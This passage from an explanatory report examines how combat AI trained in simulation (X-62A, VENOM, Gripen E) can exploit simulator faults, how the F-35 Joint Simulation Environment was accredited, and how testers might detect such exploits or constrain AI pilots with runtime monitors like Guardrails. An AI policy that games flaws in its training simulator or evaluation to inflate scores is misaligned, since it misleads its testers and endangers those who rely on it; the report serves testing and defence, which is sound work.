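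The company calls the intercepts successful, but it does not define success, say how many attempts failed or describe how hard the T-38 manoeuvred to escape. It also says the infrared feeds are classified, so outsiders cannot compare them with the data the agent trained on. Kohler's *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades*, the Air Force's own account, confirms the live sensor and the airborne target but adds no measurements. Neither account mentions a simulated missile shot. If there was none, HAVE HEAT tested how the agent reached a firing position but not whether a shot from there would have worked.

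Radar will be harder to check. The Air Force is fitting the X-62A with a new radar, PhantomStrike, and expects to finish installing it and complete some limited flight tests by the end of 2026. More elaborate tests should resume early in 2027. The Aviationist's *X-62 VISTA Conducts AI-Controlled Intercepts with IRST Pod* (2026) quotes a 2024 request to industry in which the Air Force envisioned AI that would control a radar directly, including in combinations of modes that no human could use.

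Letting an agent control the radar would create a new opportunity for exploits, because the agent could seek out errors in the simulation instead of only exploiting those in the data it happens to receive. For example, if a simulated radar finds targets too easily when it switches rapidly between two modes, training will favour rapid switching. Flights with a real radar and a real target would expose this fault, but flights with simulated radar returns would not.

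### Moving beyond visual range

The newer programmes are turning to fights at long range. In September 2026, Aviation Week's *DARPA Prepares To Tackle Next CCA Autonomy Challenge* described mock dogfights by AI as routine and air combat beyond visual range as the next step. ("CCA" stands for Collaborative Combat Aircraft, the Air Force's planned uncrewed jets that will fly alongside crewed ones.)

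In July 2026, DARPA (2026) announced that an AI agent was flying an F-16 from the VENOM project at Eglin Air Force Base in Florida. Unlike the one-of-a-kind X-62A, the VENOM jets are standard F-16s with an added kit that lets the pilot hand control to the AI or take it back with a switch. DARPA will use them in its Artificial Intelligence Reinforcements programme, which focuses on fights beyond visual range with several aircraft on each side. The announcement does not mention an opponent, a weapon or any comparison with simulation, so it shows only that an agent can fly a VENOM jet. DARPA's outgoing programme manager, James Valpiani, said that "many hard questions remain" about how combat AI will perform and whether people can trust it.

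In November 2026 the Swedish manufacturer Saab said it had flown its own AI agents on the Gripen E fighter. According to the company's account, relayed in Halldale Group's *AI Agent Flies Fighter in Combat Trials*, the agents trained for millions of simulated flight hours before one controlled the aircraft in beyond-visual-range scenarios. The article says this capability "has now been validated under real flight conditions", but it does not give the number of flights or say whether the targets, radar contacts and missiles were real. If all of them were simulated, the flights validated little more than the agent's ability to fly the aircraft.

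The table shows how much of each fight was real, as far as the public accounts go.

| Test | Opponent or threat | Source of target information | Weapon |
|---|---|---|---|
| X-62A, December 2022 | Simulated | Simulated | Simulated |
| X-62A dogfights, from September 2023 | Crewed F-16 | People locked on (2024 tests) | No live fire |
| Have Remy, autumn 2025 | Simulated missile | Simulated warning | Simulated |
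| HAVE HEAT, April 2026 | Crewed T-38 | Real infrared sensor | None reported |
| VENOM, July 2026 | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported |
| Gripen E, November 2026 | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported |

The aircraft was real in every case. But none of these accounts gives a figure for how closely simulation and flight agreed.

The unchecked parts of the simulation matter more as air combat shifts to long range. A dogfight depends heavily on how tightly each aircraft can turn and how steadily it can aim, which a flight test measures well. Beyond visual range, the outcome depends more on who detects whom first, when each side fires and how far the missiles can reach. *A survey of air combat behavior modeling using machine learning* (Gorton, Strand and Brathen, 2024) describes these fights as generally less acrobatic and more strategic. An agent that needs only gentle turns could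 match its simulated flight path almost perfectly while relying on a radar or missile model that is badly wrong.

Simulated opponents pose the same problem. A scripted enemy that always turns away at the same distance will do so whether the AI's own aircraft is real or simulated, so a policy that has learned to exploit this behaviour will also win in the air. A crewed opponent is a better check, though friendly pilots may not fight as an enemy's would.

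### Training with more than one simulator

Researchers at the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment have built a system that could expose errors of this kind before any flight. *Learning Environment for the Air Domain (LEAD)* (Strand, Gorton and colleagues, 2023) describes a training program that can connect to different combat simulators through a military standard for linking them. An agent could start learning in one simulator and continue in another, or learn across several.

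In the missile example, an aircraft using the late turn survives 95 per cent of attacks in the faulty simulator. In two other simulators, whose seekers search again for a lost target, it might survive 20 per cent in each, which would bring the average to 45 per cent. A sound evasive manoeuvre with survival rates of 80, 75 and 70 per cent would average 75 per cent, so training across all three simulators would favour it. Even without retraining, the fall from 95 to 20 per cent would show engineers that the late turn needs investigating. The method fails if all three simulators make the same simplification, which is a real danger when their developers use the same reference data or copy each other's code.

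LEAD had not yet run such an experiment in 2023. Its own simulator is fast but ignores gravity and air pressure, and Strand and colleagues had yet to validate its flight model properly. In the one experiment they report, they trained a wingman to hold formation with a leader that flew straight. The policy came within 250 metres of its assigned position in 7,597 of 9,000 tests, but about half of the training runs produced policies that had apparently learned nothing. The agents had not yet learned to use weapons. The researchers had connected another company's simulator, but used it only to display the aircraft.

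The survey by Gorton and colleagues suggests that many simulators are available. They found none that appeared in more than three studies, and many teams had built their own. About half of the studies included weapons, but only a few let the agent control when it used its radar or countermeasures. Gorton and colleagues favor standardizing simulators so that researchers can compare results. But if everyone trained in one standard simulator, every agent could learn the same exploits. A shared simulator is safer as a test for agents trained elsewhere. The survey describes a similar project, the Air Force Research Laboratory's Not So Grand Challenge, in which nine companies developed agents and tested them in a common simulation.

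DARPA's Artificial Intelligence Reinforcements programme has also sought simulation models that estimate the uncertainty in their own predictions. Such a model would return a range of survival rates instead of a single figure. For example, it might give 65 to 80 per cent for the sound evasion, which resembles recorded missile firings, and 10 to 95 per cent for the late turn, which resembles none of them. An algorithm trained on the lower end of each range would choose the sound evasion. The July 2026 announcement says only that the programme will improve the "speed and predictivity" of model development, and reports no results from this approach.

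The idea resembles the penalty for disagreement between networks that Li and colleagues used with their walking robot, and it has the same weakness. It works only if the ranges are wide wherever the model is wrong, and Singh's audit found that the robot's system greatly understated its errors. A programmer who is sure that a missile never searches for a target it has lost would give the late turn a narrow range around 95 per cent.

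The third approach is to make the simulator more faithful. Dantas and colleagues expect an agent to keep more of what it has learned if its simulator closely reproduces real aircraft, sensors and weapons. The Brazilian Air Force's Institute for Advanced Studies developed their simulator, which models radars, radar warning receivers, data links and missiles. Fighter pilots who watched recordings of the agents recognised mutual support and coordinated manoeuvres from their own training. But the researchers acknowledge that they have not compared the agents' behaviour with real flight data, and that opponents that never adapt may have made the policy too specialised.

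Their design does limit what the policy can exploit. The policy learns only how to manoeuvre when engaging the enemy, while fixed rules written by experts handle collisions and reactions to threats, so it cannot learn a trick like the late turn. Its reward depends on angles and speeds rather than kills, so the simulated missiles affect training mainly by ending a fight when they destroy an aircraft.

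Dantas and colleagues plan to add the probability of a kill to the reward. This would bring the reward closer to the purpose of the fight, since a good angle matters little if the missile misses. But it would also make the reward depend directly on the missile model, so a policy could increase its reward by firing from positions where the model overestimates the probability of a kill.

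## Accrediting a combat simulator: the F-35 Joint Simulation Environment

A more faithful simulator leaves a policy fewer errors to exploit, but someone has to decide when it is faithful enough. The US armed forces do this through a formal procedure called accreditation, and the Joint Simulation Environment (JSE) shows how demanding it can be. At the JSE, on a naval air station in Maryland, pilots in mock cockpits fly simulated F-35 fighters against simulated aircraft and air defences. A government team took on building the JSE in 2015 and expected to finish in 2017. The JSE received accreditation in September 2023, for a test with human pilots.

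### Who decides, and for what use

The US Department of Defense (DoD) sets the general rules in Instruction 5000.61. In the current version, DoD (2024) ties both validation and accreditation to a "specific intended use", so no simulator is valid or accredited in general. The statement of intended use must cover the kind of problem (such as whether to field a weapon), how people will apply the simulator (for instance, with human crews or in automatic runs with random variations), and the kind of results they will use.

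The Defense Intelligence Agency has the final word on whether a simulator represents foreign forces accurately, and each service generally has the final word on its own forces. A separate DoD manual, *Modeling and Simulation Verification, Validation, and Accreditation for Operational Test and Evaluation* (2024), covers simulators for operational testing, which tries out a weapon under realistic combat conditions. It gives the accreditation decision to the operational test agency, the service organisation responsible for those trials. The Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) reviews the evidence for the programmes it oversees.

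The paperwork follows a military standard, DoD's *MIL-STD-3022* (2012), which has templates for a verification and validation plan and report, and for an accreditation plan and report. The accreditation plan comes early because it sets how much error is acceptable before anyone knows how well the simulator will perform.

Suppose the plan allows a simulated radar's detection range to differ from the real one by 5 per cent. On real flights, the jet's radar detects a target at 100 kilometres on average, but the simulated radar detects it at 110, so it fails. Engineers can shorten the simulated range to match, but they then need new flights to validate the radar model, because DoD forbids validating a simulator with data used to create, fit or train it.

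The manual also requires testers to list the conditions they will vary and any important ones they will not, because a simulator may be valid in only some conditions. It recommends methods such as space-filling designs, which spread test points across the whole range of conditions. For conditions without live data, testers can compare the simulator with a more detailed model, check how sensitive its results are to its assumptions, or ask experts. They may have to withhold accreditation for those conditions.

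Both 2024 documents are newer than the JSE's accreditation, which took place under a 2009 version of the instruction and earlier DOT&E memoranda.

### Why the F-35 needed a simulator

A new US fighter has to complete an initial operational test before the Pentagon decides on full-rate production. Smith (2018) explained in *Joint Simulation Environment*, a Navy presentation, that a significant percentage of the F-35's test points could not be carried out on open-air ranges, which lacked the newest enemy systems and could not reproduce them in realistic numbers. The test plan therefore assigned 64 mission trials, 42 per cent of the total, to a simulator, according to DOT&E's *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter (JSF)* for the 2022 fiscal year.

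The simulator was especially hard to validate because testers needed it for fights that no range could stage. They could compare the simulated F-35 with a real one, and the simulated threats with intelligence about the real systems, but they had no recordings of real fights of this kind to compare with the complete simulated battle.

Lockheed Martin, which makes the F-35, was originally building a simulator called the Verification Simulation (VSim) for the test. DOT&E's early report *F-35 JSF* warned of a significant risk that the programme would fail to validate VSim. *Pentagon Tester Warns Against F-35 Block Buy*, an article by the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight (POGO), quotes a later DOT&E report that blamed "inadequate leadership and management" at both the programme office and the contractor. POGO also says VSim fell far behind schedule despite spending of $250 million.

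In 2015 the F-35 Joint Program Office moved the work to a government team that it ran with the Navy. The government owned the new simulator but still depended on Lockheed Martin for its central part, a digital model of the aircraft called F-35 In-A-Box. The government could not build its own copy of the jet's software from scratch in two years.

 Licensing problems with Lockheed Martin's model later delayed upgrades to the JSE.

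### Eight years of building and checking

DOT&E's report for 2021 says the schedule slipped "nearly year-for-year" after 2015 because the team had underestimated the work of integrating and accrediting such a complex simulator. The team had to connect the F-35 model to many others, including models of missiles, radars and enemy aircraft.

Validation also required test flights, which the rest of the programme needed too. In 2017, with flight testing behind schedule, the programme deleted some planned test points, including, according to DOT&E's report for that year, points needed to validate the simulator. Cutting them saved flight time but left less evidence for a later accreditation decision.

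In 2020 DOT&E objected to the programme office's decision to move the JSE under its office for training simulators. DOT&E worried that the simulator might not keep enough fidelity for scored tests. Measuring how many pilots would survive can require more fidelity than teaching them a procedure.

The team's basic validation method was to fly a real F-35 on a range, have a pilot fly the same scenario in the simulator, and compare the two. At the component level, the team checked individual models against flight data. At the system level, it checked that the models worked correctly together, because models that are each correct alone can still produce errors when combined. For example, if an accurate aircraft model sends its position to an accurate missile model ten times a second, and the aircraft and missile are closing at 1,000 metres per second, the missile may steer using a distance that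 is wrong by up to 100 metres.

By October 2022, the accreditation authority had rated 74 per cent of the component packages as likely to pass, and the team had two known faults left to fix before the trials. DOT&E still expected the remaining checks to uncover more faults.

Late that year the operational test team proposed what the Air Force Operational Test and Evaluation Center (AFOTEC) calls a "non-traditional" approach. The team joined the validation work and took over management of the JSE programme. AFOTEC credits this with speeding up accreditation. Because the people waiting to use the simulator were now helping to run and check it, DOT&E's outside review became more important.

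### The 64 trials

On 1 September 2023 the F-35 executive committee accredited the JSE "with limitations". The programme office certified it as ready, and DOT&E approved the rest of the test plan. Crews flew 11 trials of defence against enemy aircraft, 22 of defence against cruise missiles, and 31 that combined attacks on aircraft, ground targets and air defences. They finished on 21 September.

The simulator went into the trials with 65 known deficiencies against its requirements. DOT&E's report for 2023 says these affected the F-35 model, the simulated battlespace, and other models of friendly and enemy systems, but does not describe them individually. DOT&E assessed the measures taken to limit their effects and judged that the test would be adequate. It is normal to accredit a simulator with known deficiencies, since a fault in a ship model, for example, may not matter in a trial without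 ships.

In February 2024 DOT&E completed its classified report on the whole test, which also included 89 open-air missions and 75 live weapon events. DOT&E noted later that year that the report supported the March decision to approve full-rate production. The programme had already built more than 900 jets before this approval, according to Breaking Defense (2023).

The director, Douglas Schmidt, wrote in DOT&E's 2024 annual report that the JSE had "enabled adequate testing of the F-35". POGO, which obtained a heavily redacted copy of the classified report, criticised the approval in *F-35 Testing Report Reveals Problems with Production Decisions* for coming despite many deficiencies. Its criticism concerns the aircraft and the decision, and does not show that the simulator gave wrong results. Outsiders cannot judge whether it did, because the results and the comparisons with flight data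 are secret.

Validation of the JSE continued after accreditation. Schmidt (2024) told a congressional subcommittee in April that the F-35 and F-22 still needed full integration with Open-Air Battle Shaping, a system that records mock battles on ranges, assesses simulated shots and removes "killed" aircraft in real time. He said this was necessary to know how the jets would perform against an adversary and to validate the JSE.

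### A new aircraft model needs a new accreditation

The 2023 accreditation applied to one version of the F-35. DOT&E's 2025 fiscal year report, *F-35 Lightning II*, describes the work needed to accredit the next one. Engineers began installing a new aircraft model in August 2024. They planned to deliver a first version of the model by the end of 2025, validate it during 2026 and obtain formal accreditation early in the 2027 fiscal year, which began in October 2026. The process would take more than two years.

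The programme planned to fund only two more models after this one, while DOT&E wants one for every release of new capabilities. DOT&E also reports that none of the services has measured the F-35's visibility to radar in flight since the initial operational test. If the simulator relies on the old measurements, it may gradually come to overstate the jets' stealth as their coatings wear.

The JSE is expanding. Schmidt listed new sites at Edwards and Nellis air force bases, and work to add the F-22 and F/A-18. The Nellis site was due to open by the end of 2025 with up to 12 F-35 cockpits and four F-22 cockpits. AFOTEC also promotes the JSE for training and developing tactics. DOT&E's 2025 report describes the JSE's use for crewed aircraft and does not mention using it to train AI.

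### The same simulator with a learning system

Human crews fly a limited number of trials, using tactics they mostly learned elsewhere, so testers can predict many of the conditions crews will meet and focus validation on those conditions. A learning system may fly millions of trials, and training pushes it towards whichever conditions earn the most reward.

Suppose that whether an aircraft survives a missile depends on six conditions: altitude, speed, distance, crossing angle, missile type and jamming. If each has ten possible bands, there are a million combinations. In reality, aircraft survive 70 per cent of the time in every combination. The simulator is correct except when altitude, distance and crossing angle each fall in one particular band, which happens in one combination in a thousand. In those combinations, a fault makes the missile always miss.

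Suppose crews meet all the combinations equally often. Their simulated survival rate is:

0.999 × 70% + 0.001 × 100% = 70.03%

The fault changes the crews' result by 0.03 percentage points. If each of 64 trials included ten missile attacks, the fault would affect fewer than one of the 640 attacks on average. It would be reasonable to accredit this simulator to measure the crews' survival.

Now let an AI train in it. While it still flies nearly at random, it will meet the fault about 100 times in its first 100,000 attacks, and it will survive every time. It can influence its altitude, distance and crossing angle, so training can teach it to seek out the faulty combination. If it succeeds in 80 per cent of attacks, its simulated survival rate is:

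0.8 × 100% + 0.2 × 70% = 94%

The AI's real survival rate is still 70 per cent. Its apparent advantage of 24 percentage points over the crews comes entirely from the 0.1 per cent of conditions where the simulator is wrong. If the real survival rate in those conditions is 40 per cent, the AI will survive only 46 per cent of real attacks and do much worse than the crews.

Ordinary validation would probably miss the fault. If testers compared the simulator with reality in 100 randomly chosen combinations, they would have a 90 per cent chance of never trying a faulty one. They would need about 3,000 comparisons for a 95 per cent chance of finding one. Even then, they would have a 74 per cent chance of missing a fault that affected only one combination in 10,000. A single flight can provide many measurements, but most come from similar conditions.

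The JSE's 65 known deficiencies would also need a new assessment. Testers could judge the simulator for crews by asking how much each deficiency mattered in the planned scenarios, but for a learning system they would have to ask how much a policy could gain by triggering it. Many would be harmless, because they make the fight harder or because no action by the aircraft can trigger them. But a policy could build its tactics around a deficiency that testers had safely ignored because crews would rarely encounter it.

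### Accrediting a simulator to train AI

Accreditation could be extended to cover this. DoD's definition of intended use already includes how people will apply a simulator, so "training a policy by reinforcement learning" could be a separate use with its own criteria. Getting evidence that a simulator meets those criteria is harder, and is a separate issue from DoD's rules for AI systems themselves.

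The most useful evidence would come from the conditions that a trained policy chooses most often. In the example, random checks needed about 3,000 comparisons to find the fault reliably. Once the policy makes 80 per cent of its attacks in the faulty combination, two comparisons drawn at random from all its attacks have a 96 per cent chance of including it. Developers should train a policy first, identify the conditions it chooses most often, and then collect live data in them. DoD's manual already calls for a repeated cycle of prediction, live testing and refinement, which could include this step.

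One round would not be enough, because a policy retrained in the corrected simulator may find another fault. Each round would also need new live data, because testers would have used the previous data to correct the simulator. They could find errors faster by training other policies specifically to look for them, as Dann and colleagues proposed. They could stop when several newly trained policies did no better in simulation than the live evidence could support.

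Live evidence about missiles is the hardest to get. Testers cannot measure survival by firing at crewed jets, but they can fly a real missile's seeker on another aircraft without releasing the missile. This could show whether the seeker loses track of a jet during the manoeuvre the policy uses most. Testers may have only intelligence estimates of enemy missiles, and would then need to run the policy against every version of the missile consistent with those estimates. If survival falls from 94 to 70 per cent against one plausible version, the policy's advantage is unproven.

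The accreditation would also have to cover more than one policy. Engineers reprogrammed the X-62A's agents almost daily, whereas the JSE's new aircraft model needs more than two years to reach accreditation, so an accreditation tied to a single policy would be out of date before it was granted. The accreditation could instead specify the training algorithm, the reward, the permitted manoeuvres and the maximum amount of training, since longer training finds more of the simulator's faults. Software limits could keep the policy within the validated conditions, as the frequency cap did for the robotic fish.

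The JSE may be too slow for this kind of training. Trials with pilots have to run in real time, and a million ten-minute fights run one after another would take 19 years. Developers would probably need many copies of the JSE or a faster, simplified version, which would be a different simulator and need its own validation.

A more modest option is to train policies elsewhere and use the JSE only to test them. This is closer to the use it is already accredited for, and the JSE could expose exploits as any independent second simulator can. The JSE would still need accreditation for the new use, because an AI may fly in ways no crew would. Testers would also have to limit the number of attempts, because developers who submitted thousands of policies and kept the highest scorer would be selecting for errors in the JSE as well.

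## Testing combat AI that was trained in simulation

Accreditation covers the simulator, but the AI trained in it needs its own tests. A test can expose a simulator exploit only if it differs from the training simulator where that simulator is wrong. Current American rules do not guarantee that tests will differ in this way, and the rules for reinforcement learning are still incomplete.

### What the American rules cover

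The US Department of Defense's instructions and manuals set out what testers must do, and its guidebooks explain how to do it, according to CSIAC (2025), one of the department's information centres. *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) covers operational testing of AI-enabled and autonomous systems. It concentrates on supervised learning, in which a system learns from labelled examples, such as photographs marked "tank" or "lorry". It does not apply to reinforcement learning, the method used to train Falco, but the department plans to extend it once test procedures for reinforcement learning systems mature.

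A policy trained in simulation to fly a fighter must pass tests under the department's general rules. A directive on autonomous weapons also requires one review before formal development and another before fielding. But operational testers have no procedures written for AI trained this way.

The manual's main safeguard, an independent set of test data, would also need rethinking. This data must share no examples with the training data, stay hidden from the developers, include unfamiliar conditions and allow for false inputs. The safeguard works well for a program that recognises tanks, because one that has merely memorised its training photographs will fail on new ones. But a reinforcement learning policy has no fixed set of training examples, since it generates its own experience in the simulator. Testing it from new starting positions would produce new fights with the same faulty physics,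 so testers would need a separate simulator that the developers never see.

Simulations used in operational testing must go through verification, validation and accreditation, but the manual envisages a common simulation environment shared by developers and operational testers, from development through to user training. Sharing saves money and makes results easier to compare, but it also means that any fault in the simulator used for training will be present in testing.

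To cover behaviour outside tested conditions, test plans must account for anything in a realistic environment that could push the system beyond its expected limits. Testers must also record unexpected behaviour and gather evidence across the whole range of operating conditions. These rules suit a system that breaks down in unfamiliar surroundings, but a policy that learned to exploit a simulator flaw may never seem to leave its expected limits, because it behaves as it did in training and scores well.

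The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) includes reinforcement learning but leaves a fuller discussion to later editions. It makes detecting "reward hacking", another name for specification gaming, a key task for testers. Its example is of a flawed reward, in which an office rewards staff for the number of forms they process and gets sloppy work. A separate chapter warns that features missing from a simulation, or small errors in its timing, can make a system behave differently than it would in reality. A simulator exploit combines reward hacking with this kind of simulation error.

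The reward is an unreliable measure of a policy that exploits its simulator, because the exploit inflates it. The guidebook also calls the reward the "natural metric" for a reinforcement learning system, on the grounds that any better measure would make a better reward, but some better measures are too expensive to train on. Nobody can fire a real missile after each of a million practice fights, but a few real shots can help to judge the finished policy.

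The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) gives the most useful advice on this problem. It recommends independent, government-owned simulators to keep testing separate from the developer's goals. It also advises testers to use simulation to complement live tests, not replace them, and lists overreliance on simulated results as a risk. Because these measures are only recommended, a programme can skip them and still comply with the guidebook.

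### When one simulator does both jobs

In the earlier example, a late turn defeats a simulated missile 95 per cent of the time because the missile never searches for a target it has lost. If testers ran 1,000 new attacks in the training simulator and the aircraft survived 950, the statistical margin of error would be about 1.4 percentage points. Against a real missile, the aircraft would survive only 20 per cent of the time, so the simulator's estimate would be 75 points too high. Running a million attacks would shrink the margin of error almost to zero but would not correct the estimate.

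Testers can avoid this by running the policy in a second simulator. The manual recommends a general form of this check, differential testing, in which testers give similar programs the same input and treat any disagreement as a sign of a fault. Army Technology describes a DARPA programme that sets aside its first 18 months for transferring autonomous systems from one simulator to another, and the next 18 for transferring them from simulation to reality.

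The value of a second simulator depends on how independently it was built. Suppose there is a 30 per cent chance that any other team took the same shortcut with the missile's seeker as the team that built the training simulator. If two other teams worked separately, there is a 9 per cent chance that both their simulators contain the fault. If both teams copied the seeker from the same intelligence report, the chance is still 30 per cent, so adding the third simulator does not improve the odds of catching the fault.

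A lower score in the second simulator does not prove that the policy was exploiting the first. The second may just be harder. Testers can separate the two explanations by running a standard tactic alongside the learned one, as in this invented example of survival rates:

| | Training simulator | Second simulator, outcome A | Second simulator, outcome B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned tactic | 95% | 60% | 82% |
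| Standard tactic | 80% | 74% | 68% |
| Advantage of learned tactic | +15 points | −14 points | +14 points |

In outcome B, both tactics do worse by a similar amount, so the learned tactic is probably sound and the second simulator is harder. In outcome A, the learned tactic loses its whole advantage. Engineers should then find out how the simulators differ and which is right, because the second could be wrong.

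Withholding part of the physics from training is a cheaper check than building a complete second simulator. Before training starts, testers write several versions of the missile model, each with different rules for what the seeker does when it loses its target, and set one aside for testing. A policy that beats the training versions but fails against the withheld one depends on details that nobody has confirmed. This check cannot find faults that all the versions share, and it is no longer independent once developers have retrained a policy to beat the withheld version.

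### Searching for failures, and for suspicious successes

The Department of Defense's autonomy guidebook recommends automated searches for outliers and boundaries. A program varies the conditions of a simulated test to find those where the system behaves abnormally or its results change sharply. Such searches can cover far more conditions than people could, and they show where live tests would be most informative. But the guidebook acknowledges that they need a sufficiently representative simulation. In the faulty missile simulator, a search for failures would find the cases where the simulated missile hits, but not the far more numerous cases where only a real missile would hit.

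To find exploits, testers should also look for successes that seem too good. One sign is a large jump in results after a small change in behaviour. If survival rises from 40 to 95 per cent when the turn starts a twentieth of a second later, a threshold in the program may be responsible. Real aircraft can also behave this way; the AI guidebook notes that their performance can change abruptly near the speed of sound. A jump is therefore a reason for engineers to check the code, which may turn out to be correct.

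Another method from the Department of Defense's AI guidebook is metamorphic testing, which is useful when testers don't know the correct result but do know how a given change should affect it. For instance, rotating an entire simulated dogfight by 90 degrees should not change who wins over many fights, and neither should halving the simulator's time step, if the step was already short enough. Karl Sims's twitching swimmers would have failed the time-step check, because a shorter step would have given them less false energy and slowed them down. The missile that stops searching would pass, because it does so at any step length.

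### Asking experts why a tactic works

The AI guidebook advises testers to establish that a system makes its decisions "for the right reasons", and has not just been lucky in the tests. One diagnostic it describes is to retrain the system without one of its inputs and see how much changes. If a fighter policy's survival rate falls sharply without the missile's exact distance, the policy depends on perfect state information that a real warning sensor may not supply. The diagnostic does little to show whether the simulated missile behaves like a real one.

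Experienced pilots can often judge that better, though strangeness alone is a poor guide. According to the autonomy guidebook, a machine's best method may differ greatly from a person's. Experts who reject every odd manoeuvre will therefore discard real discoveries, and they will approve the late turn if they accept every manoeuvre that is familiar.

It would be more useful to ask experts to write down what must be true for a tactic to work. The late turn, for example, works only if the missile loses sight of the aircraft and fails to find it again within two seconds. Engineers can test that claim by flying a real seeker. Experts may miss the true mechanism, especially if the policy combines several small advantages, but testers can at least try to disprove a written explanation.

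### How much a few live trials can show

Only live trials can test the AI against whatever every simulator has left out, but they are scarce. The number of trials needed depends on the size of the simulator's error. If the simulated survival rate of 95 per cent were right, two missiles in a row would have a 1 in 400 chance of both hitting, so two hits would be strong evidence of a fault. Small errors are much harder to detect. Testers would need about 110 shots to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that a predicted survival rate of 80 per cent is really 70 per cent, even if they accepted a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm.

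This suits the search for exploits, since the worst ones are large errors in a tactic that the policy uses constantly. Testers still have to choose the right trials. The AI guidebook quotes a recommendation from the Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, to run thousands of simulated tests and then live tests of "corner cases", or unusual extremes. But an exploit may be part of the policy's everyday behaviour, so live trials should also include the conditions the policy chooses most often.

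Uncrewed aircraft allow harsher tests. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, recommends that the Defense Department broaden its test safety policies because the failure of an uncrewed system poses a different risk to human life. Testers could fire a missile without a warhead at an uncrewed jet flown by the AI, which they would never do with a pilot aboard. They might lose the jet, and they would still need to obtain or imitate the enemy's missile.

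### Auditing whether a simulator decided the score

*When the Simulator Fails, Not the Policy* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, October 2026) shows how researchers can trace a result to a fault in a simulator. The study examined simulated benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks for comparing robot policies. In one task, a policy called LingBot-VA put a can in a basket and let go. Within a few thousandths of a second, the can's speed rose from 0.2 to 22 metres per second, though no part of the robot was touching it. The can flew out of the basket, and the benchmark recorded a failure.

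The researchers built an auditing tool, SimuGuard, which works in four steps:

1. It records the robot's commands and the position, speed and contacts of every object at each step of the physics.
2. It flags any object that shoots away from a contact faster than gravity or the robot can explain.
3. It replays the whole episode from the start, reproducing every number exactly.
4. It replays the episode again with one setting changed, such as the maximum speed at which the physics engine pushes overlapping objects apart.

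Because everything else is identical, any difference in the outcome comes from the changed setting. This is why the third step matters. It would need care in air combat, where Lockheed's engineers found that the same inputs could lead to different simulated fights on two types of processor.

The audit traced the problem to a fixed threshold in PhysX, the physics engine. The threshold caused errors on very small pieces of the basket's thin wall, so the engine registered an overlap of about 2 centimetres between the can and the wall when the two were not touching. The engine removed this false overlap in a single step by moving the can 21.5 millimetres in 4 milliseconds, a speed of 5.4 metres per second, and the can shot away. Zhou and colleagues ran the collision code by itself on the recorded positions and reproduced all 20 false contacts that they had traced. None appeared with the much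 smaller threshold from a later version of PhysX.

How much the fault distorted the scores depends on the method of correction. The table gives success rates on five tasks that involve putting objects into containers, for LingBot-VA and a second policy, HyVLA:

| Way of scoring | LingBot-VA | HyVLA |
|---|---|---|
| As the benchmark reported it | 83.1% | 90.0% |
| Flagged episodes replayed with the setting changed | 87.3% | 91.0% |
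| Flagged episodes left out | 98.0% | 95.6% |
| New episodes with the setting changed throughout | 87.1% | 78.4% |

Each method has a weakness. Replays use the robot's recorded movements, which may no longer fit once the can stays put. Leaving out flagged episodes gives a fair result only if they were no harder than the rest. New episodes let the policy react to the changed setting, but the change may also interfere with something the task needs. This may be why HyVLA's success rate on one basket task fell from 95 to 45.5 per cent. An auditor who looked only at that drop might have concluded that the policy was using an exploit.

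Repairing the cause with a smaller threshold gave clearer results than suppressing the symptom. LingBot-VA succeeded in 98 of 100 new episodes, up from 89, and no object shot away. The repaired engine's ranking of five policies also followed their ranking on a real robot.

In this study the fault mostly lowered the policies' scores, whereas an exploit would raise them. But 19 of LingBot-VA's successful episodes on these tasks also contained the fault, and a can thrown into the air sometimes landed back in the basket. On the can task, HyVLA's score fell from 80 to 75 per cent in the replays, so at least one success became a failure. Either the fault had helped, or the robot had reacted to the throw with movements that made no sense without it. Successes are easy to neglect because nobody complains about them, but an audit for exploits would have to examine them as closely as failures.

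The first two steps would not catch every fault in a combat simulator. A program can flag a can that leaps from a basket because that breaks the laws of physics, but a missile that stops searching breaks no such law. The fourth step is more promising, because testers could rerun a winning fight and change one rule each time. A fast simulator with 200 rules could easily manage the 200 reruns. If changing the seeker's search rule turns the win into a loss and changing the other 199 makes little difference, engineers know which rule to check against real evidence. The policy should be free to react in these reruns, and testers should repeat them over many fights. Even then, testers can vary only the rules that the simulator contains, so they could not have discovered this way that the AlphaDogfight scoring ignored collisions.

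### Guardrails around an AI pilot

Since no check finds every exploit, engineers also limit what a faulty policy can do. The usual method is runtime assurance, in which a simpler program monitors the AI and overrides it if the AI approaches a limit. In September 2024, the US Air Force Test Pilot School flew one such system, Guardrails, on the X-62A.

Guardrails needs a model of how the aircraft moves, a limit to enforce, and a backup manoeuvre such as a return to level flight. It continually predicts what would happen if the backup manoeuvre began now. When the predicted path comes close to a limit, it blends the two sets of commands:

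command sent = (1 − λ) × pilot's command + λ × backup command

When the aircraft is well inside the limits, λ is 0 and the pilot has full control. As it nears them, λ rises towards 1, where the backup takes over completely. Older systems tend to switch abruptly to a recovery manoeuvre, which keeps the aircraft safe but interrupts whatever it was doing.

*Safety Guardrails in the Sky* reports 14 test scenarios in five flights. They covered limits on g-forces, minimum and maximum altitudes, the edges of a permitted area, and combinations of these. The pilot tried to break the limits, and Guardrails enforced them every time. A person gave the commands in all 14 scenarios, so the flights did not test how Guardrails and an AI agent would interact. An agent might push against a limit in ways a pilot would not think of, or handle the aircraft badly after an override left it in an unfamiliar position.

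The system also depends on its model. Suppose an aircraft is diving at 30 degrees and 300 metres per second, and the model predicts that it can pull up at 40 metres per second squared. It would then need about 300 metres of height to level out. If the real aircraft can manage only 30 metres per second squared, it needs about 400 metres, and a recovery that starts at the last moment will end about 100 metres below the height limit. An unmodelled delay of half a second would use another 75 metres of height. A cautious margin can allow for such errors, and flight tests can measure them, so this model is much easier to trust than a model of an enemy's missile.

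Guardrails such as g-force and altitude limits prevent particular kinds of harm, but they would not stop the late turn, which can stay within every limit while the missile closes in. The policy would still prefer the turn, and the aircraft would be lost.

Runtime assurance also complicates testing. The AI guidebook warns that adding it creates a larger system with new ways to fail, in which it is harder to tell what caused a poor result. Testers can still learn from the overrides if they record each one. If a policy needs frequent correction in flight but rarely did in simulation, the simulator's flight model probably has a gap.

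### New drones and fewer independent testers

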